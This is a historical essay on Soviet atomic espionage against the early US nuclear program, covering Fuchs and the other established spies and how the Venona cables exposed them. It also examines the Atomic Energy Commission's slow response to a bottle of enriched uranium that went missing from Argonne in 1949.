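The Soviet Union already had much of the information it needed to build an atomic bomb while the Commission and the armed services were arguing over who should hold the American ones. Its agents had obtained this information from New York, Chicago and Los Alamos during the war, when the Army ran the program. The Commission took over on 1 January 1947 without knowing that Soviet spies had worked at Los Alamos.

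### The established cases

In April 1951 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that three people had definitely passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the wartime project: Klaus Fuchs, Alan Nunn May and David Greenglass. Later disclosures in the United States and Russia added Theodore Hall, George Koval and Oscar Seborer.

| Spy and site | Who cleared him | Access | What he passed | After 1 January 1947 | Identified |
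|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, British physicist; New York and Los Alamos | Britain; the Army accepted its word | December 1943 to June 1946 | Gaseous diffusion, bomb design, ideas for a hydrogen bomb | Visited the US as a British delegate in November 1947; still spying in Britain | August–September 1949 |
| Hall, American physicist; Los Alamos | Army | 1944 to June 1946 | Description of the plutonium bomb; methods of purifying plutonium | Reported Soviet contacts in 1948 and 1949; no known access | January 1950 in secret; publicly in 1995 |
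| Greenglass, Army machinist; Los Alamos | Army | Summer 1944 to 1946 | Sketches of the bomb and of moulds for its explosive charges; names of staff | In touch with Soviet agents until 1950; no known access | June 1950 |
| Koval, American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence; Oak Ridge and Dayton | Army | Wartime Army service | Information on both sites, including the bomb's initiator | No known access | Publicly in 2007 |
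| Seborer, Army electrical engineer; Los Alamos | Army | Wartime Army service | Unknown | No known access | Publicly by 2020 |
| May, British physicist; Montreal, with visits to Chicago | Britain; the Army accepted its word | January 1943 to September 1945 | A written report; samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 | In prison | 1945–46, through Gouzenko |

As far as anyone knows, none of the six still worked in the American program when the Commission took over. The Army had removed Hall without realising that he had been in touch with Soviet intelligence since the autumn of 1944. It withdrew his clearance in June 1946 because his English sister-in-law had jokingly asked him to send a bomb for Guy Fawkes Day, and because he had been receiving left-wing publications.

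The Joint Committee added a fourth man to its own list, the Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo. He worked on reactors for the Anglo-Canadian team from 1943, visited the Chicago laboratory in 1944 and stayed in Canada through 1948. He then moved to Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory, and in September 1950 disappeared with his family into the Soviet bloc. The committee ranked him second only to Fuchs because of how much he knew, although it admitted that he might have passed nothing before he fled. Nobody had shown that he spied while he was in the West.

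### What the Army caught

Army counterintelligence found Soviet agents during the war. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army's investigations uncovered about a hundred instances of espionage. From 1943 Army counterintelligence placed undercover agents in laboratories and plants, and its surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers.

Its main successes were at Berkeley and Chicago. By February 1943 the FBI and the Army knew that information was leaking from Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory. In October 1942 a Communist Party leader had told an employee to keep his job there to learn about the secret work. He and others gave information to Party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and kept them under observation.

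A Soviet agent with engineering training contacted several employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. By the time the FBI discovered him in April 1944, he had sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. The laboratory dismissed his suspected sources. One of them, a reserve officer whom the Army had posted to northern Canada, had highly classified papers in his baggage. Security officers arranged to confiscate the papers and had him sent to the Pacific.

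Quietly removing suspects made sense in wartime because it stopped the leaks without a public trial, but it left the Commission with suspicions never tested in court. In 1951 the Joint Committee still listed allegations of espionage against Clarence Hiskey, who had worked at Chicago, and Joseph Weinberg of Berkeley as unproven.

The Army may have done worse at Los Alamos than at Berkeley partly because Soviet methods changed. At Berkeley the information passed through Communist Party members, and investigators were already watching some of them. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a documentary history published by two American intelligence agencies, says that Soviet intelligence later took direct control of agents it had been running with the Party. Fuchs and Greenglass gave their papers to a courier, Harry Gold, and surveillance of Party officials was less likely to reveal that link.

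The National Counterintelligence Center says the Army discovered the Los Alamos espionage in late summer 1945. That date is hard to believe, at least in the case of the men the Center names. Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos until June 1946, Greenglass left the Army that year without being charged, and the FBI did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949.

### Fuchs and the British mission

Fuchs joined the Communists as a student at Kiel and fled to Britain after Hitler came to power. During the war the physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited him for secret work at Birmingham. Fuchs said in his confession that when he learned what the work was for, he decided to inform the Soviet Union and made contact through a member of the Communist Party. By 1941 the British government knew that the Gestapo had described him as a German Communist, but it could not check the claim, and the Gestapo was an unreliable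 source on refugees.

Fuchs reached the United States in December 1943 with a British scientific mission, under an agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to share atomic work. The British assured the Army in writing that he was trustworthy. The Army did not ask what evidence they had because, according to the Joint Committee, Britain was a sovereign nation. Groves needed British scientists quickly, and demanding their files might have offended an ally. But the Army relied on an investigation it had never seen when it gave Fuchs some of its most valuable secrets.

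In April 1943 the FBI agreed not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb project unless military intelligence asked. According to the FBI's summary of the Fuchs case, the Manhattan District gave the bureau Fuchs's name on 28 March 1944, after the bureau had asked about the British mission, and reported in August that he was moving to Los Alamos. The District never asked for an investigation. In February 1950 Hoover testified that the project's authorities had not notified him about Fuchs at the time, according to the news report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information* (Papers Past). The FBI's summary suggests that this testimony was at best incomplete.

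In New York, Fuchs was one of three British scientists with complete access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, the process that later became Oak Ridge's only method of separating uranium-235. At Los Alamos he worked under Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division, who later said that Fuchs "knew everything we did". Fuchs's knowledge included early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. Compartmentalization limited what most workers could betray, but it offered little protection against a theorist whose job was to understand how the parts fitted together.

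Fuchs left North America on 29 June 1946 and soon became head of theoretical physics at Harwell. In 1947 he met a new Soviet handler, Alexander Feklisov, at a London pub, according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*.

### The visit of November 1947

On 22 October 1947 the British Commonwealth Scientific Office in Washington asked Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, to clear Fuchs for a visit. Wilson did so on 7 November, and Fuchs landed in New York four days later. The FBI found no record that the Commission had asked it to investigate Fuchs or even check his name.

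A memorandum written the day after Fuchs's arrest, published by the Truman Library (1950), gives a harsher version. It records Under Secretary Early's statement that Wilson had accepted Fuchs on the basis of letters Fuchs himself presented, and had neglected the regular security channels. The FBI's account, which describes an official request and a written reply, is more specific and probably more reliable. In both versions, the FBI knew nothing about the visit.

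Fuchs came as a British delegate to a conference on declassification. The United States, Britain and Canada had a common guide to which wartime atomic information they could release, and they wanted to apply it in the same way. The delegates were deciding how to protect the remaining secrets, many of which Fuchs had already given to the Soviet Union.

The Commission said in 1950 that the conference had covered only fields the three countries had shared during the war, and that Fuchs had discussed only nonsecret science at Argonne. If so, he probably learned little about weapons that he had not known in 1946. He may still have learned which subjects the three governments most wanted to hide, which could have helped Soviet scientists identify the most important stolen papers.

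Fuchs also visited four old friends who had worked at Los Alamos. According to FBI interviews, he saw Bethe and Richard Feynman at Cornell, and Victor Weisskopf and Martin Deutsch in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Fuchs's sister lived. He told the FBI that he knew of no espionage by any of them. But what old colleagues said to each other over dinner was harder to restrict than what they discussed at Argonne.

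The Commission could not have known in November 1947 that Fuchs was a spy, because the evidence that exposed him did not yet exist in readable form. It might have learned that his past needed explaining. In September 1949 the FBI listed three pieces of information about him for British intelligence:

- His name was in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a suspect in the Canadian spy case.
- A captured German document listed him among Soviet agents and Communists.
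- The husband of his sister in Massachusetts had been a member of the Communist Party.

The notebook had been among the Canadian papers since 1946, but Time's *SPIES* reports that for a long time nobody thought its mention of Fuchs was significant. A clerk searching the files in 1947 might have found all three items, or none if nobody had indexed them under Fuchs's name. They would have proved nothing, because an address in a colleague's notebook is weak evidence and a Nazi list of Communists could have included any opponent of Hitler. Together, though, they would have justified asking London about Fuchs.

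Wilson explained in 1950 that the Commission accepted British and Canadian investigations of their own people, just as those governments accepted American ones. This continued the Army's practice and had an advantage, since an American investigator would have struggled to check a man who had spent his life in Germany and Britain. The FBI thought the Act required an investigation anyway. In March 1950 it proposed that the foreign service send a written report on each visitor, who would also fill in a questionnaire for the bureau.

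That rule would have been sensible in 1947. Sixteen days passed between the request and its approval, probably too few for a check of the FBI's central files, so the Commission would have had to hurry the check or delay the visit. A conference about declassification could surely have waited two weeks.

### How the cables led to Fuchs

The project that exposed Fuchs was later codenamed Venona. Soviet officials in the United States sent coded telegrams to Moscow over commercial lines, and the US Army began collecting copies in 1939. By the time the work ended in 1980, American and allied codebreakers had read parts of more than 2,900 messages sent between 1940 and 1948.

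A Soviet clerk first turned a message into numbers with a codebook, and then added random digits from a "one-time pad". This system is unbreakable if the clerk uses each page of the pad only once. But the Soviet Union had issued some duplicate pages, so that two messages sometimes had the same random digits added to them. Suppose that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are digits from two coded messages, *k* is the random digit added to both, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the results. Then

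*c*₁ − *c*₂ = (*p*₁ + *k*) − (*p*₂ + *k*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂

If a clerk adds the same random digit to a digit in each of two messages, subtracting one result from the other cancels the random digit. For example, if the original digits are 9 and 4 and the random digit is 7, the clerk sends 6 and 1, because he does not carry tens, and the difference is still 5. An analyst who guesses a common phrase in one message can use these differences to test what the other contains. He must still work out what the codebook numbers mean, which is one reason the translations took years.

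The codebreaker Meredith Gardner worked with Robert Lamphere of the FBI. In 1948 Gardner asked Lamphere for copies of Russian commercial messages from 1944, and the Nuclear Museum reports that these helped him make major progress. But the cables generally used cover names for agents, so reading a message did not by itself identify the spy.

One of the cover names was REST. In April 1949 Lamphere showed material about him to British intelligence officers, who tried to identify him. On 29 August the FBI obtained a scientific document from the untidy files the Commission had inherited. REST had given the document to Soviet intelligence in June 1944, and its author was K. Fuchs.

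Fuchs's name as the author of the document was a strong lead but not proof, because someone else could have passed it on. The British investigated through the autumn. Fuchs had told security officials at Harwell that his father was moving to the Soviet zone of Germany. When they confronted him with evidence that he had given away information in New York, he first denied it, but he confessed early in 1950. The British kept the cables out of court, so the prosecution depended on his confession. The court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

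The FBI could not interview Fuchs until 20 May. The British government said that questioning by a foreign agency would be unprecedented, and MI5 feared that a new interrogator would disturb the trust its own had built with him. Hoover's outrage had some justification, since more than three months passed between the arrest and the interview while people in Fuchs's American network remained free. Fuchs then identified photographs of Gold, and Gold's evidence helped lead investigators to Greenglass, whose sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, were convicted of conspiracy in March 1951. Shortly before Greenglass's arrest, Soviet agents had given him $5,000 and instructions to flee through Mexico.

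### Who was allowed to know

Very few people knew about the cables. MI5's director told Hoover that security rules allowed him to discuss intercepted messages only with people specially cleared to know about them. Truman decided to intensify work on the hydrogen bomb a few days before the public learned about Fuchs. According to the White House, he found out about Fuchs before the public did, but not in time for that decision.

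The CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage* lists an official's complaint, dated 9 February 1950, that the government's atomic intelligence committee had not received counterespionage information of intelligence value. The committee studied foreign atomic programs, so it clearly could have used the news that the Soviet Union had a source at Los Alamos, Fuchs. The FBI had by then known about him for more than four months.

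Hall benefited most from the secrecy. In January 1950 codebreakers found a cable that gave his real name, slightly misspelled. That August their agency, AFSA (1950), claimed that the FBI had arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring, although Hall was free and a graduate student in Chicago. The FBI questioned him in March 1951, but the government never charged him. Officials later explained that the cable was their only evidence and that using it would have revealed to the Soviet Union that its code was broken. An FBI official also thought a court would reject the cable as hearsay.

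It was reasonable to keep Venona secret while the codebreakers were still using it to find agents, but the Soviet Union may already have had some warning. According to Benson and Warner, Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, told a grand jury that during the war an aide to Roosevelt had passed on news that the Americans were close to breaking a Russian code. The public did not see the Venona messages until 1995. In *The Fuchs Case*, Robert Chadwell Williams calls the way the government discovered Fuchs a political secret kept from the public.

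### Why checks on associations missed them

Several of the spies had Communist associations that an investigator might have found. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen, Fuchs had been a student Communist, and May had secretly been a Communist before the war. The Americans did not investigate Fuchs or May at all. Greenglass had a record in New York, but the Army either did not find it or did not consider it serious enough to keep him out of Los Alamos.

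Once the men were inside the program, their behaviour revealed little. Fuchs and Pontecorvo were known for following security rules scrupulously, and both avoided political argument. Deutsch told the FBI that Fuchs was the only scientist he remembered staying silent when others at Los Alamos discussed whether the Soviet Union should learn about the bomb. He said almost every scientist there discussed the question, and some thought scientists should tell the Soviets themselves if Washington refused.

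Left-wing associations were also a poor way to identify spies, because many loyal scientists had them. The Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people in the three-nation project could have given the Soviet Union information of sweeping importance. Suppose there were 400 such people, that 60 had left-wing associations, and that five were spies, four of them among the 60. Excluding all 60 would stop four spies and leave one in place, but it would also remove 56 loyal specialists, which during the war could have delayed the bomb considerably.

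The Army also sometimes watched the wrong person. It had Oppenheimer watched because of his past, but accepted a British letter vouching for Fuchs, who worked in the same laboratory. A better check would have scrutinized everyone with wide access equally, whoever vouched for them. Even that would probably have missed Hall, who was eighteen when he was hired and had not yet contacted Soviet intelligence.

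### How much time the Soviet Union gained

The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass together had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It argued mainly that spies let Soviet scientists avoid expensive mistakes. The United States had built three plants using different processes to separate uranium-235 because it did not know which would work best. After the war it relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion, and Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union about that process from the beginning. The committee accepted that Soviet scientists could eventually have built a bomb without help.

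Other estimates were mostly similar. Groves thought Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviet Union a year, and Oppenheimer said Fuchs's spying might well have saved as much as a year. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as the Commission's chairman, put the time saved at one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. William Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer, thought at least three years had been saved, and possibly ten.

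These people knew how long the American work had taken, but not what Soviet scientists had discovered for themselves. In June 1951 Britain's prime minister told Parliament that the government could only imagine what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

Saving time on the design also does not necessarily bring a bomb forward by the same amount. A country needs a working design and enough fissionable material, so

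date of first bomb = the later of (design ready, material ready)

If, for example, stolen information let the Soviets finish a bomb design in 1948 instead of 1951, but their reactors could not produce enough plutonium until 1949, the spies would have saved three years of design work but brought the bomb forward by only two. If the design would have been ready in 1949 anyway, the spies would not have brought the bomb forward at all, although Soviet scientists would have had more time to test their work.

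This matters in assessing Fuchs because, as the Joint Committee recognised, his special knowledge of production concerned uranium-235 more than plutonium. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used plutonium and closely resembled the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The resemblance is good evidence that the stolen design helped, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the Soviet Union could find uranium and build reactors.

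Historians now have evidence that the committee did not have, especially about Hall. Two spies who did not know about each other had described the same weapon, so Soviet scientists could compare their reports and be more confident that neither was an American deception. In the foreword to Benson and Warner's volume, William Crowell of the National Security Agency wrote that no one could still doubt that Soviet espionage in the 1940s was widespread and successful. That does not establish how many months the espionage saved. A gain of one to two years seems plausible, but Laurence's upper figure seems too high given how much the Soviet Union had to build for itself.

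### Whether the handover helped Soviet intelligence

Almost all the known losses of secrets came before the handover. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and May had passed their most important American secrets by the middle of 1946, and Koval's and Seborer's known access also dated from their wartime service. The Commission could not recover this information, and an earlier or later transfer would not have prevented its loss.

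An early warning of a leak came at the beginning of February 1947, when Bernard Baruch, who had represented the United States in talks on international control, testified in secret to the Joint Committee. The *New York Times* reported that he believed Soviet delegates had used phrases and asked questions that depended on classified information. The committee later connected this with Fuchs, but May or another source could also have explained it. The lead was too vague to identify anyone, but it was a good reason to review which foreign scientists had known the most, starting with those the Army had never investigated.

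Some access continued through the handover because the Commission kept relying on British clearances. Fuchs's visit is the clearest documented case, although nobody has shown that the Soviet Union gained much from it. The case of Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet agent, is harder to assess. From January 1947 to August 1948, he dealt with the political side of atomic energy at the British embassy in Washington, including talks on cooperation between the three governments. The British foreign secretary told Parliament that Maclean had no access to confidential technical information (Hansard, 1951). Even if that was right, Maclean could have reported what the governments wanted from each other and where they disagreed.

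The evidence for espionage inside the Commission's own sites is weaker. Despite Thomas's charges about Clinton Laboratories, none of the six established spies worked there under the Commission. According to later accounts, Hall met Soviet agents again in 1948 and 1949, which is believable because he had worked with them before and they would have wanted him back. But he had no clearance after June 1946 and was studying at the University of Chicago. The university ran Argonne for the Commission, which might have given him useful acquaintances but not access to the laboratory's secrets. He could have repeated what he remembered from Los Alamos or carried information for someone else, but the meetings alone are poor evidence for either.

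No loss of information to Soviet intelligence is known to have resulted from the handover itself. The handover could have caused one, because documents were missing, lines of authority were uncertain and thousands of people were still waiting for an FBI investigation. The Commission admitted Fuchs in 1947 on British assurances, but the Army would very probably have done the same, since it had trusted those assurances throughout the war. The Commission's mistake was to keep relying on them after the Act had given it the FBI's help.

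### Few known cases after 1947

In 1951 the Joint Committee said that no successful atomic espionage against the United States was known to have occurred after mid-1946. Later discoveries have not clearly contradicted this, but the statement was less reassuring than it sounded because the committee's list of proven cases omitted half the spies in the table. The public did not learn about Koval until 2007, and historians identified Seborer only after his death.

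The number of known spies depends on how many there were and how likely investigators were to find them:

expected known spies = actual spies × chance of finding each one

If ten spies each had a 60 per cent chance of discovery, six would be discovered on average. If five spies each had a 20 per cent chance, one would be. The number of known cases would fall by five-sixths even though the number of spies had only halved.

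Security probably improved after 1947. The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union was over, most of the British mission had gone home, and the FBI was investigating the workforce. But investigators lost some advantages that had helped them find the wartime spies. Gouzenko had brought papers out of the Soviet embassy, and the Venona cables from 1944 and 1945 described agents who were already at work. Venona included no messages sent after 1948, so it could not have exposed someone recruited at Hanford in 1949.

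## The uranium missing from Argonne in 1949

The Commission could look for thefts of nuclear material by measuring its stock, whereas a spy who copied a report or memorised a design left nothing missing. On 7 February 1949 employees at Argonne National Laboratory in Chicago discovered that a bottle of enriched uranium was missing from a storage vault. The Commission took seven weeks to ask the FBI to investigate, and the public read about the loss 100 days after it was discovered.

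### How material accounting works

A laboratory keeps books for its nuclear material, recording what arrives and what leaves. From time to time it measures everything it has and compares the total with the books:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be there. A positive result means the staff found less than the books show, and a negative result means they found more. The result is almost never exactly zero, because every term is a measurement with some slight error.

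Suppose a laboratory has these figures for uranium-235 over six months:

| Item | Amount (grams) | Typical error (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 30 |
| Receipts | 2,000 | 10 |
| Shipments | 1,500 | 8 |
| Measured closing stock | 10,470 | 31 |

The books show 10,500 grams and the staff find 10,470, so the inventory difference is 30 grams. If the four errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. The typical error in the result is therefore less than their sum:

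√(30² + 10² + 8² + 31²) = 45 grams

Even if nobody had stolen any uranium, measurement error with these instruments would produce a discrepancy of more than 45 grams in either direction about one time in three. A difference of 30 grams is therefore no reason to suspect anyone.

But the same measurement error can also hide a theft. If someone took 32 grams, the most likely result would be a difference of 32 grams, which measurement error alone could also produce. A laboratory that investigated only when more than 90 grams seemed to be missing would notice about one such theft in ten. If it investigated anything over 45 grams, it would notice about four in ten, but it would also raise a false alarm after roughly one in six inventories when nothing had been stolen. Even a very large difference need not mean theft, because uranium can stick to the inside of pipes, leave in badly measured waste,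 or be weighed on a scale that always reads low.

The Argonne case started when staff looked for a particular bottle and could not find it, rather than with a calculation of this kind. Measurement error could not explain a missing bottle, so its absence was much stronger evidence that something had gone wrong than a 32-gram gap in the books would have been. Staff still could not tell whether someone had stolen the bottle, moved it or emptied it.

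### What the bottle held

The bottle contained about 289 grams of uranium, according to Hewlett and Duncan. The Commission later announced that 32 grams of uranium-235 had been unaccounted for, which implies an enrichment of about 11 per cent. The material was probably an oxide, since searchers later found traces of uranium oxide in the bottle. If 289 grams was the weight of the oxide, the bottle held only about 245 grams of uranium, and the enrichment was nearer 13 per cent.

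Either figure is far above the 0.7 per cent found in natural uranium and far below what a practical bomb requires. To make weapon material from it, a thief would have needed an enrichment plant and a great deal more of the uranium. A 1966 N.Z. Press Association dispatch, *Enough For Six Bombs*, described 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as sufficient for six weapons, or about 17 kilograms each. On that basis, one bomb would take the uranium-235 from roughly 500 such bottles.

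The loss could still have been harmful, because a foreign laboratory could have learned something from a sample far too small to explode. Alan Nunn May had given the Soviet Union samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 in 1945. Analysis of the Argonne uranium would have revealed its enrichment and perhaps some impurities left by the plant that made it. By 1949 this information was probably worth much less than what Fuchs had already supplied, but nobody at Argonne could have known that in February.

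### One hundred days

Hewlett and Duncan give the dates on which each office learned of the loss.

| Date in 1949 | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Argonne employees find the bottle missing | 0 |
| 14 February | The Commission's security officer at Argonne is told | 7 |
| 21 March | The Chicago office tells Washington | 42 |
| 28 March | The Chicago office asks the FBI to investigate | 49 |
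| 13 April | The commissioners hear of it formally | 65 |
| 27 April | The Commission tells McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman | 79 |
| 18 May | The *New York Daily News* publishes the story | 100 |

More than a third of this time, 35 days, passed between the security officer learning of the loss and the Chicago office reporting it to Washington. The office thought that somebody had misplaced the bottle, or perhaps emptied it into a metal recovery can with other material, and assigned a technician to find out. He could not tell by looking, because uranium oxide looks the same whatever its enrichment. Only careful laboratory analysis could show whether the bottle's contents were mixed with ordinary uranium in a can.

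The delay in Chicago explains less about the weeks after 21 March. By the time the commissioners formally learned of the case, officials in Washington had known for 23 days and the FBI had had it for 16 days. The commissioners then took another two weeks to tell McMahon, although the law required them to keep the Joint Committee informed.

Something very similar had happened in 1947, when news of the Los Alamos theft took 36 days to reach Lilienthal. The Commission could blame some of that delay on being new and short of staff, but it had less excuse by 1949. According to the appendix to Hewlett and Duncan, Rear Admiral John Gingrich had been director of security at headquarters since August 1947, and Alfonso Tammaro had managed the Chicago office since the end of that month.

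The *Daily News* story, headlined "Atom Bomb Uranium Vanishes", carried the byline of William Bradford Huie, a freelance writer. Hewlett and Duncan call it broadly correct. It correctly gave 28 March as the date the FBI was called in, but its date for the discovery, 14 February, was a week too late, so it slightly understated the delay.

The story overstated the danger a good deal. It said that three-quarters of a pound of a uranium-235 compound had disappeared, but only about a tenth of that weight was uranium-235. It described theft as more likely than loss and called the affair the greatest peacetime threat to national security ever discovered. It also claimed that a competent scientist could use the material for large-scale experiments towards a detonating mechanism. The bottle held only 4 per cent of the roughly 800 grams of uranium-235 needed to sustain a chain reaction when dissolved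 in ordinary water, and a bomb needs much more.

### Where the uranium went

Argonne sent its scrap to Oak Ridge, where chemists recovered the uranium. After the bottle disappeared, analysts checked containers of salvaged material, metal turnings and chemical solutions for more uranium-235 than there should have been. By the time of the Commission's public statement in May, they had traced 25 of the 32 grams, leaving seven. At the closed session with the Joint Committee on the afternoon of 18 May, Carroll Wilson, the general manager, said that over four grams and the bottle were still missing. The public statement may have used slightly older results.

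On 2 June McMahon announced that searchers had recovered the bottle, practically empty, from a buried box, the Chronicle (Levin)'s *Mystery Of Missing Uranium In U.S.A* (1949) reported. A little uranium oxide still clung to the bottle, and analysis showed that it was identical to the missing material. The searchers had dug up three boxes before they found the bottle. Men in gas masks, carrying Geiger counters, opened the boxes while FBI agents supervised, according to the Pottstown Mercury (1949). McMahon said the evidence seemed to indicate that someone had tipped the enriched uranium into a can of unenriched material by mistake. One-eighth of an ounce, about 3.5 grams, was still missing, and he hoped that the final analyses would find it.

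A small error in those analyses could account for all of that remainder. If the can already held 5,000 grams of natural uranium, containing 35.5 grams of uranium-235, adding the contents of the bottle would bring the totals to 5,289 grams of uranium and 67.5 grams of uranium-235, and raise the enrichment from 0.71 to 1.28 per cent. An analyst who weighed the mixture and measured 1.28 per cent could work out that about 32 grams of uranium-235 had been added. If he measured 1.21 per cent instead, he would calculate a total of 64 grams of uranium-235, attribute 28.5 of them to the bottle, and report 3.5 grams missing.

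Some of the powder may really have been lost. A few grams could have gone down a drain, stuck to equipment or stayed in a batch of waste that nobody tested. A thief could also have taken a pinch before the bottle was emptied. The figures do not rule out theft, but there is no other sign of it.

The recovered uranium is good evidence for the accident, though less conclusive than the totals suggest. The analysts added up amounts from many containers, and extra uranium-235 in one of them might have come from another mistake in Argonne's books. The residue matched the missing material, which proved that the searchers had the right bottle but not where its contents had gone. The two findings are much stronger together than either is alone. If a thief had taken the uranium, he would also have had to throw the bottle away with the laboratory's rubbish, and most of the missing quantity would have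 had to appear in the waste from other causes by coincidence.

### A small loss by later standards

The government eventually began to publish inventory differences routinely. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences*, which covers six months of 1977, records that the first report in the series came out that August and included figures for the government's contractors going back to 1947. The department's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2005) extends the history to September 1996 and treats inventory differences as one part of the national account, alongside production and use. "Highly enriched" normally means at least 20 per cent uranium-235, so Argonne's bottle, at 11 to 13 per cent, would have fallen below the limit.

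The 1966 case better shows the scale of loss that later officials had to worry about. The 100 kilograms belonged to a contractor with a plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, and contained about 3,000 times as much uranium-235 as the bottle. After a long investigation, the Commission concluded that the contractor had lost the material while making reactor fuel. Its survey team at the plant found no evidence that anyone had diverted uranium, but did not claim to be certain.

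The team also noted that the Apollo plant had never reported a missing item, such as a cylinder of uranium or a container waiting to be shipped. Every container was apparently where it should have been, yet enough uranium for six bombs was unaccounted for. Argonne had lost a container, but it held only a trivial amount. The Commission needed both to count containers and to measure totals, because a count alone would have missed the Apollo loss, and measured totals alone could easily have missed the Argonne bottle, since 32 grams would have fallen within the ordinary errors.

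### The loss and the delay

McMahon attributed the loss to "carelessness and negligence", which seems fair on the evidence. Enriched and natural uranium oxide look alike, so whoever picked up the bottle could probably have told which it held only from the label. Argonne could have kept enriched material in distinctively shaped containers, or required a second person to read the label and sign before anyone emptied one. Either precaution would have been little work compared with weeks of analysing waste and digging up boxes.

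The loss was still an ordinary kind of mistake, and the laboratory's own checks found it, after what the Commission said was a routine inventory. The theft of bomb documents from Los Alamos was discovered only through a tip to the FBI, so by comparison Argonne's system for detecting losses worked reasonably well.

The delay was worse because in February the staff could not tell an accident from a theft. The Chicago office had a plausible theory, which turned out to be right, but it was acting on a guess when the uranium might have been stolen. If someone had taken the bottle, the FBI would have needed to question people while they remembered who had been in the vault. The physical evidence was also being moved. Waste was going to Oak Ridge for processing, which could have mixed the missing uranium with still more material, and the bottle ended up buried.

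There was some case for searching before calling the FBI. Laboratories often found small discrepancies, and the FBI already had tens of thousands of background investigations to do for the Commission. It would soon have stopped taking reports seriously if it had received one for every inventory difference. That justified not calling the FBI over a 30-gram gap in the inventory totals, but it was a poor reason to wait when a particular bottle had disappeared from a vault, which must have happened much less often.

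The Chicago office could have searched the vault and the nearby benches for a day and then told Washington and the FBI, while the technician continued testing the waste. The two inquiries would not have interfered with each other. If the technician had found the uranium after a week, the FBI would have lost a few days of an agent's time. Waiting 49 days risked losing the only chance to catch a thief, and it made an accident look like a cover-up when the newspaper found out.

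### The Commission's answer

Lilienthal learned of the *Daily News* story on the morning of 18 May and telephoned Carleton Shugg, the deputy general manager, who had the details within a few minutes. At four o'clock Wilson and Williams, now director of production, went before the Joint Committee in closed session. Williams explained how the Commission accounted for its material, and both men assured the committee that nothing had been stolen. McMahon was relieved and said that no harm had been done.

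William Knowland, a Republican senator from California, objected at once. He could not understand how anyone in the Commission could be certain where any of its material was. Sterling Cole, a Republican representative from New York, found the time between discovery and action inexcusable.

Knowland was right to object to the assurance, because the bottle and several grams of its contents were still missing on 18 May. Wilson and Williams had good grounds for saying that theft was unlikely, but they should have said no more than that. The Commission's public statement was more careful. It said only that the remaining seven grams were "not believed to have been stolen or lost", because the analysis was still going on. The discovery of the bottle two weeks later supported what the two men had told the committee, but they could not have relied on it in May. Knowland went too far, however, if he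 meant that the Commission had no idea what it owned. Its staff had been unable to account for one small bottle among all the material at Argonne, and had then traced most of what was in it.

The Commission had almost no answer to Cole. Later that month, a Senate appropriations subcommittee under Joseph O'Mahoney, a Democrat from Wyoming, questioned Lilienthal about the uranium over two days of open hearings. He admitted that far too long had passed before anyone called the FBI, that the Commission had moved too slowly, and that the criticism was deserved. His admissions came while the Commission was also under attack for granting a fellowship to a Communist student, and they strengthened Hickenlooper's case for the congressional investigation that began on 26 May.

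Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, recognised that some people would probably always believe that spies had taken the uranium. He told his staff that nobody should avoid the duty of educating congressmen. At Oak Ridge, a scientist asked to be relieved of all work on recovering plutonium because of the danger to his reputation. His concern was reasonable, because the people who process scrap are the most likely to be near a discrepancy when someone finds one. They can also resolve it, and the Commission had just depended on them to explain the Argonne loss. If they came to expect public suspicion over every missing gram, the best of them might leave the work, and the others would have a reason not to report small errors.

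### Whether the loss went back to 1947

Nothing in the record ties the missing bottle to the Army's handover. Argonne's staff eventually found the bottle, with traces of the right uranium inside, so its disappearance was not a wartime recording error. The Commission had accepted the Manhattan District's inventory of fissionable material at the end of 1946, and an error in that inventory could have caused trouble for years, because each closing figure becomes the next opening figure. If the Army had recorded 100 grams that did not exist, a later count would have shown an apparent loss of 100 grams under the Commission.

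Argonne had grown out of the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory, and the University of Chicago ran it under both the Army and the Commission. Some of its habits in handling material may well have dated from the war, and a careless practice could have survived the transfer unnoticed. There is no specific evidence of this, though, and by February 1949 the Commission had been responsible for Argonne for 25 months, which was plenty of time to change how the laboratory labelled and stored enriched uranium.

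The Army had even less to do with the delay in reporting. The Commission had deliberately given its field offices more freedom than Groves had allowed, which may help explain why the Chicago office waited five weeks to report a missing bottle to Washington. The Commission could have preserved that freedom and still required field offices to report any missing container of fissionable material to Washington within a day.

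## The 1949 congressional investigation of the Commission

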